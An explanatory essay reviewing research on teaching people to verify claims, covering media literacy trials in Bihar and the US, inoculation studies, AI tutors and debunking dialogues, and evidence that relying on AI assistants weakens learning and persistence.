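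Two features of the trial make it harder to tell what worked. The course's 50 teachers, chosen from 400 applicants, included journalists, professors and professional fact-checkers, while a separate recruiter hired the English teachers, so some of the benefit may have come from better teaching. The pupils also learned little lateral reading in the strict sense, because most had no internet to search. They heard about fact-checking websites and reverse image searches, but mainly learned to be wary of emotional language, to ignore whether a speaker belonged to their own ethnic group, and to ask the right authority, such as a community health worker. Interviewers tested whether the pupils could judge a claim on hearing it, not whether they would check it against other evidence.

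### Six hours, one hour and a few minutes

One of the trial's researchers had already tested similar training in Bihar, and it had failed. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2021) reports an experiment with 1,224 participants that offered an hour of training at home during the 2019 general election. Trainers demonstrated two tools for checking information, left a flyer of tips, and corrected four false political stories. Two weeks later, the trained group was no better on average at identifying false stories. Supporters of the ruling party had become worse at recognising false stories that favoured their side, while the study found some improvement among everyone else.

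Amar and colleagues lean towards the view that an hour is too short and six hours are enough, and they point to a six-month programme elsewhere that also had large effects. In their own data, benefits appeared only among pupils who attended at least two sessions, or at least three for most outcomes. But nobody randomly assigned pupils to two sessions or four, and the researchers acknowledge that those who kept coming were probably keener from the start.

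The two experiments in Bihar also differed in almost every other way. The hour-long training covered politics during an election, when people have strong reasons to defend their party. The longer course covered health, taught teenagers in classes, and offered a certificate. Amar and colleagues found no sign that a family's party affected the results, but they had to guess each family's party from what local leaders said about how its caste group voted.

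Much shorter teaching can work with some audiences. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested tips that take a few minutes to read, modelled on a Facebook campaign. The tips improved discernment by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. When the same researchers delivered tips face to face in India, they found no effect. Perhaps tips mostly remind people of things they already know, which would explain why they do little for people new to the internet.

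| Teaching | People | Time | Result | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Polarization Initiative, one university | 230 | Six class sessions and homework | 2.22 out of 4, against 1.15 without it | Same term |
| Online nutrition course | 87 | Four hours | From 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13, no control group | End of course |
| Midwestern school district | 499 | Six lessons of 50 minutes | Scores doubled, to half of the points | End of semester |
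| Bihar school pupils | 13,592 | Six hours over 14 weeks | Discernment up 0.32 standard deviations | Four months (0.26) |
| Bihar, during the 2019 election | 1,224 | One hour | No average effect | Two weeks |

Longer courses seem to bring diminishing returns. Amar and colleagues cite an experiment in Côte d'Ivoire in which a four-minute video improved discernment by 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations. Their own course took about 90 times as long but had only two to three times the effect. (They also write that every earlier media literacy trial in the Global South had found no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the video's result.) A video is more efficient if its effect lasts, so the case for longer courses depends heavily on what people retain.

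*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, also found larger effects when teaching took several sessions instead of one. Effects were larger among college students than among people recruited on crowdsourcing websites. On average, training improved discernment by 0.76 standard deviations and reduced belief in false claims by 0.27 and sharing of them by 1.04.

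Some of these averages look too high. The Bihar course lasted longer than most of the training in such experiments, yet it improved discernment by less than half as much and decisions about sharing by a fifth as much. People naturally do better on a test taken straight after a lesson, when the lesson's purpose is still obvious, than on one taken weeks later in a village. Unpublished failures may also inflate the averages. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, raises this possibility about teaching people to judge health information. It also reports that reviewers looking for studies of community programmes on health literacy started with 1,117 articles and found only seven that met their criteria.

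### How long it lasts and what it costs

*Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments on media literacy published by the end of 2022. In 65 of them, researchers measured the outcome only immediately after the training. Just 13 looked at longer-term effects, and their results conflict.

Several of the 13 tested inoculation, in which people see a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. Some inoculation uses games in which players produce false news. In three tests of these games, players were still better at spotting false claims after one week, five weeks and three months, but in another the benefit had gone after two months. The effect of general tips faded faster, falling by more than half within two weeks in one experiment and disappearing after one or two weeks in others. The University of Exeter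 also reports, in its account of the experiments by Guess and colleagues, that people's ability to spot false headlines weakened over time, and it recommends regular teaching.

The Bihar course therefore held up unusually well, although some of its effects faded too. Pupils' advantage in judging sources fell from 0.21 to 0.10 standard deviations over the four months. Spacing out the sessions may have helped, since pupils had to return each time to material they had begun to forget, an approach supported by research on memory. This is a guess, because no group in the trial took all four sessions in a single week.

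A booster lesson, a short repetition some time after the course, could counter forgetting. Droog and colleagues suggest that training may need one to stay effective. None of the classroom trials described here tested boosters, and it isn't clear how often people would need them or whether they would keep attending.

Repetition would be affordable at the prices Amar and colleagues estimate for India. Their course cost about $4.84 per pupil, including development, and they think it could cost less than a dollar if ordinary schoolteachers taught it. But they had hired outside teachers because absenteeism was so common in Bihar's public schools. In a 2022 survey, only half of enrolled pupils were present on the day the surveyors visited. Switching to schoolteachers would remove some of the conditions that probably made the course work.

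The main drawback of teaching verification in American schools is the time it takes. The district's teachers needed training, and five hours of lateral reading left five fewer hours for teaching how government works. Online modules don't require teacher training, and Breakstone and colleagues propose a shared bank of modules for common college courses.

### Whether training makes people doubt true news

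Some training makes people more suspicious of news in general. The tips that Guess and colleagues tested lowered belief in false headlines and, to a lesser extent, in mainstream ones. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) reports a similar problem with cancer news, which American adults doubted more after training whether it was accurate or not. In the review by Droog and colleagues, 19 tests measured how well people recognised correct information. People got worse in ten, better in two, and stayed about the same in seven.

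Discernment is supposed to separate judgment from suspicion, and training improved it in nine of the 11 tests that measured it. But a simple gap in belief can mislead when people start out believing nearly everything that is true. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains the alternative, signal detection theory, which treats the ability to tell good items from bad and the general tendency to accept or reject them as two separate quantities. Researchers calculate them from the share of true items a person accepts, H, and the share of false items the person accepts, F:

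d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more doubt about everything.

A lesson can make pupils more suspicious without making them any better at telling true stories from false ones. Suppose a class accepts 90% of true stories and 50% of false ones before a lesson, then 80% of true stories and 33% of false ones after it. The gap grows from 40 to 47 points, but d′, which measures the ability to tell the stories apart, stays at 1.28. Meanwhile c, which measures the tendency to reject stories whether true or false, rises from −0.64 to −0.20.

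This could do real harm, because most news is true. If those pupils read 95 true stories and five false ones, they would misjudge about 12 of the 100 before the lesson and about 21 after it.

Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier inoculation experiments in this way in 2023. According to Stafford, they found that the training had made people more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false. Later studies disagree. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the best-known of these games helped people tell true Indian headlines from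 fake ones. The meta-analysis uses far more data, but an average over 33 experiments can hide a game that fails with unfamiliar material.

The results from Bihar are more reassuring. Right after the course, pupils believed true health claims slightly less than the comparison group did, but four months later the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Pupils who had taken the course believed false political stories clearly less than the comparison group did and true ones practically as much, whereas general suspicion would have lowered belief in both. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024) describes a similar pattern in Hungary. Four weeks after an exercise that cast them as experts in their own families, people believed false political news less and true news just as much as before. The overall gain in discernment was small, though, and one of the paper's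 two statistical tests did not support it.

How much a little extra doubt matters also depends on how sceptical people already are. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled ratings by 194,438 people in 40 countries. They already rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and were somewhat more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one. Training that adds suspicion would make them doubt true stories even more often. In Bihar, pupils tended to believe almost anything, and 90% trusted newspapers. Amar and colleagues argue that some added scepticism was an acceptable drawback there, particularly because well-known Indian channels had broadcast video game footage as real combat in 2025.

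Lateral reading should in principle carry less risk of this kind than a list of warning signs, because a list tells people only what to distrust, while looking up a source such as the Against Malaria Foundation can give them a reason to believe it. The American studies offer some support for this. The Digital Polarization Initiative's test included accurate items and gave full marks only for the right conclusion, but its researchers did not report d′. The website task in the nutrition course used only untrustworthy sites, so a student who had merely become cynical could have done well on it.

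### From judging headlines to checking in daily life

People can pass all of these tests and still never check anything at home. Of the 80 experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed, two measured how people behaved. In the one whose results the reviewers could compare, training made no difference to which video people chose to watch next. Most of the others asked participants to rate headlines or posts, often without letting them look anything up. This tests how well people judge plausibility, which is a useful skill but can fail when a false story is designed to seem plausible.

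The American classroom studies came closer to real checking because students could search the live internet. But they still received strong hints that people don't get when a relative forwards a rumour. The instructions in the nutrition course told students they could open a new tab and search if it helped, and the students knew somebody would read their answers.

Asking people about their habits doesn't solve the problem. Before the civics course, students at the university in the Digital Polarization Initiative said they used lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% did so successfully on even one of the four problems. After the course, the trained students performed much better, yet their self-reported use of lateral reading had not risen significantly more than the other students'. This mismatch also makes it hard to interpret the Bihar pupils' reports that they checked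 facts more often after their course.

Amar and colleagues tried to avoid relying on such self-reports. They let pupils choose between a subscription to a serious newspaper and one to an entertainment magazine as a lottery prize, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors", who would help the local government correct rumours in a crisis. Overall, the course had no effect on these choices. Boys who had taken it became more willing to act against misinformation, but girls did not, even though both had improved equally at judging claims. The researchers attribute this to local norms that discourage girls from confronting others or taking a public role.

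Pfänder and Altay draw a more radical conclusion from how well people already judge news when asked. If most people have the skill, they argue, it may be more useful to work on their motivation, or to change the settings in which they come across news, than to teach them to spot false stories. Their argument fits the headlines in their data, which fact-checkers had already shown to be false and which many people could reject on sight. It fits the websites in the American studies less well. There, 84 of 87 college students never left the page, although they had an open browser and permission to search.

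## The case that assistants can teach people to verify

People who ask an assistant whether a claim is true have at least decided to look beyond the page, which nearly all the students in the nutrition course failed to do before their lessons. Those who think assistants can teach verification want to use that moment to teach it. A course has to find practice material and hope that students remember the method when they meet a real rumour months later. An assistant is available when the rumour arrives, so the parent with the message about cough syrup could learn how to check a source while still worried about the medicine. Each new rumour would provide another lesson, giving people the repetition that most courses lack. Assistants could also reach far more people than any teacher, since millions already use them.

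Mike Caulfield, who developed the SIFT routine, responds in *SIFT for AI* to the objection that students who ask a chatbot for ideas have handed over their thinking. He argues that beginners cannot come up with the half-dozen most important questions about a scientific study, because that takes years of experience. Once a chatbot has listed the questions, though, students are "capable of engaging in verification, evaluation, synthesis and exploration". He compares the chatbot's answer to a rough map that students use to explore a subject. He expects students with guidance and good materials to build "the foundational knowledge, skills, and understandings to do it on their own".

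His experience before chatbots somewhat supports this. Students who learned SIFT looked up so many publications on Wikipedia that many ended up knowing a lot about the news media, although nobody had taught them that directly. But they looked the publications up themselves, and might have learned less if a chatbot had done it for them.

### Cognitive apprenticeship

The theory behind this view is cognitive apprenticeship, which the education researchers Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman set out in the late 1980s. Pupils cannot watch a teacher understand a paragraph the way an apprentice tailor watches a master cut cloth, so the researchers wanted experts to think aloud while doing the task (modelling). The learner then tries it while the expert watches and corrects (coaching) and does the parts that are still too hard (scaffolding). The expert gradually withdraws this help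 as the learner improves (fading). Along the way, learners explain their reasoning and compare it with the expert's.

A tutor who taught verification like this might first look up the herbal shop behind the cough syrup message and explain why it did so before reading the article. With the next rumour, the tutor would ask the parent where to look first and correct a poor choice. A few rumours later, the tutor might only need to ask, "Who runs this site?", and eventually the parent would need no hints.

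The usual chatbot exchange contains little of this. The parent asks a question and gets a verdict, an explanation and some links. This is a sort of modelling, because it shows which evidence mattered, but it usually leaves out the dead ends and the reasons for passing over other sources. The assistant has nothing to coach, since the parent has not attempted anything. Its support also never fades, so the hundredth question gets as full an answer as the first. To fade its help, an assistant would need some record of what the user can already do, and would have to withhold answers the user had asked for. Some companies offer learning modes that hold back answers, but people who want a quick verdict have little reason to switch them on.

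Software could supply the missing steps, and AI tutors already do well in other subjects. *StudentBench* (2026) compared text-based AI tutors with human tutors who taught one-to-one over video calls. Students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned equally well from both, to within a quarter of a standard deviation. But those students had come to learn, while someone with a worrying message about medicine usually just wants to know if it is true.

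### Caulfield's prompts and exercises

For about two years after the release of ChatGPT, Caulfield told people who asked for a "SIFT for AI" that SIFT itself was enough. He changed his mind after a conference in October 2024 and began writing long instructions that make a chatbot investigate a claim. *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released* offered one set for Anthropic's assistant. Using it required a $20-a-month subscription, so he cut it down to fit a free tool inside ChatGPT, announced in *Deep Background GPT Released*.

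With Deep Background, the user enters a one- or two-sentence claim. AACE, an association for computing in education, recommends following up with "another round" to make the chatbot check its own work, "source table" to list the sources, and "context report" for a summary. The chatbot searches for conflicting sources and sorts the evidence by how it supports or undermines the claim. In *Mike Caulfield /projects/*, Caulfield calls Deep Background a "contextualization prompt" and compares it to a research assistant who leaves the conclusions to the researcher.

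Deep Background's commands may teach people the good habit of not settling for a first answer. But the chatbot still chooses the searches and assesses the sources, so someone could use Deep Background for years without deciding where to look.

Caulfield's classroom exercises demand more. In one, students start with a report that seems to show that chocolate improves memory. They ask an AI search tool about it and follow the links to the original paper, which is often two clicks away. The paper's highlights mention flavanols, a group of compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. Next, students complete a prompt that asks the AI for the evidence for a claim, the rebuttals and the strength of each. They have to write the claim themselves, which many find hard. "This study shows that chocolate increases recall" is a narrower claim than "eating chocolate improves memory", and the two need different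 evidence. Students then discuss the results in pairs and might notice, for example, that a long-term study of older adults tested supplements, not chocolate bars.

This exercise comes much closer to an apprenticeship, but mainly because a teacher picks the example, questions the students and decides when they need less help. It supports using AI in lessons more than it supports expecting people to learn from AI alone. Caulfield says the exercise impressed participants on two campuses, but he reports no test of what they learned. He also found that some students had always struggled with SIFT because of poor reading comprehension, and a table full of studies and rebuttals would hardly make it easier for them.

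### Systems that suggest what to ask

Most of the Stanford undergraduates never thought to ask who ran minimumwage.com, so a system that merely suggested the question could have helped them. *ReadProbe* (2023) was an early demonstration of a language model that supports lateral reading. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test search systems on shared tasks, then turned the idea into a contest. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke describe the first round in *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*. Systems had to generate questions that readers should ask about a news article and find documents that would help answer such questions. The contest used 50 articles about events in 2021 and 2022, according to TREC.

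The organisers describe its 2025 successor, DRAGUN, in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026). For each of 30 articles, a system had to rank ten questions by importance and write a 250-word report on what a reader should know before trusting the article. The system was not supposed to give a verdict. The rules excluded questions vague enough to suit any article, such as whether other sources corroborate it.

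To score the entries, three assessors researched each article on the open web, and one of them merged their notes into a list of up to ten questions with short answers. Each essential question counted for four points, each useful question for two and each background question for one. For an article in *The Verge* about a lawsuit against Apple, one essential question was what *The Verge* is.

The reports fully covered only 5% of the answers the assessors wanted and partly covered another 8%. These figures average over weak and strong entries, and no 250-word report could have included everything, since the typical article had about 18 expected answers. Contradictions were rare, at 0.8%. A reader who relied on these reports would therefore have missed something important more often than they learned something false.

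DRAGUN measured the quality of the questions and reports, not what people learned from reading them. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026), which describes one of the entries, acknowledges that only user studies can show whether such systems improve readers' judgment. Good questions can show readers what to ask, but a reader who always receives ten has no need to think of any. A tutor would probably ask for the reader's own questions first and then show the ones they missed.

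### A tutor that argues back

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built an AI tutor, LFTutor, that does make people try first. It teaches them to recognise bad arguments, which is related to verification but does not involve checking sources. They first simulated lessons with GPT-4o, a model that is now old, and found it a poor teacher. In 53% of the dialogues it never explicitly challenged the student, in 60% it repeated what the student had said without adding anything, and in 90% it relied on a single strategy, advising the student to consider the broader context.

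LFTutor instead looks for what is missing from each student reply. If the student gives no evidence, it asks for some. If the evidence does not obviously support the conclusion, it challenges the assumption that connects them. If the argument is complete but flawed, it offers a rebuttal. It also keeps a list of the points in dispute, so a student who repeats an old argument has to find a new one. In one example, a student thinks a politician is unfit for office because of a friend's scandals, and the tutor asks when the friend's behaviour has ever harmed the politician's work.

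Twenty people tried LFTutor and rated it above ordinary language models. Such ratings are weak evidence of learning because people can misjudge what helps them learn. Most undergraduates, for example, believe cramming works better than spreading out their study. Even a student who learned a lot from LFTutor could believe a well-argued article based on an invented recall notice.

### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

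There is much stronger evidence that conversations with AI can correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the model, which either argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

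In the first experiment, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation. More than a quarter of the people who received it ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, average belief had not detectably risen. Earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had achieved much less.

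A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The few participants who named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, showed no significant fall in belief.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a later experiment on beliefs tied to prejudice, with 1,224 people. Dialogues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points relative to a control group. Simply telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory did much less. After a month, the effect had shrunk by about half, mostly because belief in the control group had fallen too. Among people who had the dialogue, average belief fell from 82 to 67 and had risen only to 70 a month later.

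### Why the dialogues work

Such conversations differ from an ordinary leaflet in many ways, any of which might explain the effect. People may defer to a machine that seems neutral, or appreciate a patient listener. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
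| *First experiment* | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

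Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that ban, the model's replies still described the theory as false, but they relied on stories and appeals to empathy. They contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, instead of about 13. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited the facts and logic. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports another experiment, in which the dialogues also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

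The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so some of the other features may matter a little. The ban removed sources and reasoned argument along with the facts, so the result cannot show which of these mattered most. Still, the result is encouraging for teaching verification because it suggests that even firm believers respond to good evidence.

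The result for the single message is less encouraging. It had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth, the part most like tutoring, added little that the experiment could detect.

### A changed belief and a skill

Participants in these experiments did almost no verification themselves. The model chose the evidence, presented it and explained what followed from it. Someone who learns that a horizontal rod held up the flag on the Moon can answer one argument that the Moon landings were faked, but has no better idea of how to check a rumour about cough syrup. A change in belief that lasts two months shows that people retained what they learned, but not that they can use it to check other claims.

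The first of the 2024 experiments showed some signs of transfer. Average belief in 15 conspiracy theories other than the one discussed fell by about three points, and most of this fall remained two months later. But all 15 theories were false, so the result would have been the same if people had merely become more sceptical of everything.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper test by asking about an event that happened after the dialogue. Days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, some people who suspected a conspiracy had a debunking dialogue about the attack. The dialogue lowered their belief by about seven points relative to a control group. Two months later, a Secret Service agent found another gunman hiding on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who answered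 a second survey, those who had received the dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people.

The researchers repeated the experiment after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The immediate effect was again about seven points, but this time it did not carry over to a new event. A month later, 872 believers answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan, and those who had received the dialogue were just as suspicious as the others. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. The second follow-up deserves more weight because it was larger and the researchers had registered its analysis in advance.

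The content of the conversations may help explain the difference. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and more on general advice, such as waiting for evidence and consulting credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model mostly argued from the details of the case. General advice about handling breaking news is more useful for the next story than facts about a particular gunman. No experiment has directly compared the two approaches, and the events also differed in other ways.

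*Just the Facts* also reports a finding from the first 2024 experiment that counts against a broader change in how people think. About 12 days after the conversation, participants the model had argued with scored practically the same as the control group on a questionnaire about their willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. A questionnaire is a crude substitute for the test Trattner suggests, which would use new claims, without the AI, a week or two after practice.

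## The case that assistants weaken the habit of checking

In the debunking dialogues, the model did the checking and the believer read the result. Critics expect most everyday use of AI assistants to look like this and to leave people worse at checking. People become good at a task by doing it, including the parts that are slow or go wrong, so a tool that does the task for them takes away their practice. A parent who asks an assistant about the cough syrup doesn't have to think of a search, choose among ten results or decide whether to trust the regulator or the newspaper. The parent may get good answers to a hundred such questions without doing any of these things.

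The harm would depend on how well people can already check claims. Journalists and librarians who do it well might lose the skill through disuse, which researchers call deskilling. Most people have little skill to lose, but they might never acquire it. Writers on medical training have called this problem "never-skilling".

### Why effort should help

Spacing out study sessions and testing oneself are two of the "desirable difficulties" that the psychologist Robert Bjork named in the 1990s. Mixing different kinds of problem also helps, because learners have to work out which method each problem needs instead of repeating the last method. Choosing a method is worth practising because they will have to do it themselves when they face a problem alone.

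But a difficulty is only desirable if the learner can overcome it. Historian K's searches about minimumwage.com kept returning the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and probably learned little from the struggle.

Another desirable difficulty is having to produce an answer instead of reading it. In 1978, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf had people either read pairs of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or produce the second word from its first letter. People remembered the words they produced better than the words they read, even though getting from "rapid" and an "f" to "fast" takes hardly any effort. Psychologists call this the generation effect.

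One parent might ask who would gain from the syrup rumour and guess that it was a rival seller, while another might read the same idea in an assistant's reply. The generation effect suggests that the first parent will remember the idea better. But remembering one fact about a herbal shop is very different from knowing how to investigate the next website, so the effect supports the critics only indirectly.

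### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants where machines had taken over most of the routine control. Designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machines and take over when something went wrong. But operators who rarely ran the plant by hand became worse at it, and they had to take over in unusual conditions, when the job was hardest. Operators of more reliable machines got even less practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

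Studies of pilots support part of this argument. According to Trattner, pilots in automated cockpits get worse at flying skills they seldom practise, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots rely less on autopilot so that they can cope when it fails.

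An assistant that checks claims could create the same problem. It would handle famous rumours well, but those are also the easiest to check by hand because so many people have written about them. It would do worse on a story published that morning about a local school. Users would have to judge that story themselves, with less practice than if they had never used the assistant.

### Mathematics with answers on request

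In the autumn of 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment at a large high school in Turkey to test whether AI help interferes with learning. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers varied only the practice, assigning each class to one kind. The groups were still comparable because the school places most pupils in classes at random.

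Some classes practised with textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, where GPT-4 had instructions to tutor the student but also to follow the student's requests carefully. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The model had to ask for the student's own work first, begin with as little help as possible and never give the full solution.

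Pupils with only textbooks and notes scored 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised scores by 14 percentage points and GPT Tutor by 36. On the exam, the textbook group scored 32% and the GPT Base group about five points less, a relative drop of 17%. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

GPT Base gave a correct answer only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that pupils learned its faulty reasoning. They matched each exam problem with a similar practice problem and checked whether pupils did especially badly on the exam problem when the model had often reasoned wrongly on the practice version. The model's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its errors in logic, although high school pupils should catch them fairly easily. Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the most likely explanation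 for these results is that many of them copied the answers without working through them.

Pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but they did not measurably outscore pupils who had used a textbook, even though the tutor had more than doubled practice scores. GPT Tutor had the correct answers and also withheld them from pupils, so it isn't clear which safeguard prevented the harm.

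### Homework in a Chinese county

A few supervised sessions can't show what happens when pupils choose their own tools and use them for years. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. Hardly any used AI in 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025. The researchers compared how each user's scores changed after they started using AI with how scores changed over the same months among pupils who never used it.

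After about six months of AI use, homework scores had risen by 18% and the average time for an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to around 45, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

The losses on the entrance exams took about two years to appear in full, compared with six months for the monthly exams. Monthly exams test recent lessons, while entrance exams cover several years of work. If AI had eroded what pupils already knew, their entrance scores should have dropped sooner. The slow decline fits better with pupils failing to learn new material while keeping most of what they had already learned.

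This was an observational study, so something other than AI could explain part of the result. A pupil who loses interest in school might start using AI and also do worse in exams. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had almost identical scores and trends beforehand, and that only five non-users ever had a comparable drop within six months. These are good answers, but the fall in monthly scores is 1.4 standard deviations, which is enormous for education research. (It would be about half that for a single subject, because averaging several subjects reduces the variation in scores.) The study also relies on pupils' own reports of when they started using AI.

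About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users and still got high marks, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. These users accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores to them, though they may have been more conscientious. The loss after five months of use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers adapted.

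### Giving up sooner

Checking a claim takes patience as well as skill, and many of the volunteers in the Althea study soon lost patience. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with a total of 1,222 American adults, on whether using AI makes people give up more easily.

In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and some had the model GPT-5 in a sidebar with each answer ready. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone from the start.

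Part of this gap may have come from a flaw in the analysis. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not weak participants who had got their answers from the AI. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap narrowed. People who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. They skipped 10% of the problems and the control group skipped 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effects were clearer in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

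Performance seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose what to ask, so the difference may partly reflect motivation, although both kinds of users had similar earlier test scores.

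The people who did worse had probably missed useful practice or lost patience, since nobody forgets how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. If so, they could also discourage lateral reading, which takes minutes when an assistant takes seconds. But the participants earned the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and some may have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts even an hour.

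### Learning from errors

People who do a task themselves can learn a lot from fixing their own mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write all the code, then gave everyone a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50%, roughly four points below the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

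The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why a program fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. All the participants were new to Trio, so the experiment shows people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

The researchers then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. The lowest average, 24%, came from four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code or confirm that it was right. Asking for that confirmation is close to asking an assistant whether a claim is true. These groups are far too small to prove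 anything, though, and people who were already struggling may have asked for more help.

The researchers also had difficulty keeping people from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the programmers told to work without it used it anyway. Any take-home test of how well people verify claims without an assistant will face the same problem.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They noted that using AI might either train doctors or deskill them. The centres still performed some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare unassisted results before and after its introduction. Doctors found an adenoma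 in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that all 19 doctors at the four Polish centres were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the decline. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, puts the plausible size of the decline at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at every centre, though The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly.

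The study was observational, and the researchers did not randomly assign patients to examinations without AI. They adjusted for age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways, or working conditions may have changed. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to a machine pointing things out. The result for patients would be the same, but carelessness should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

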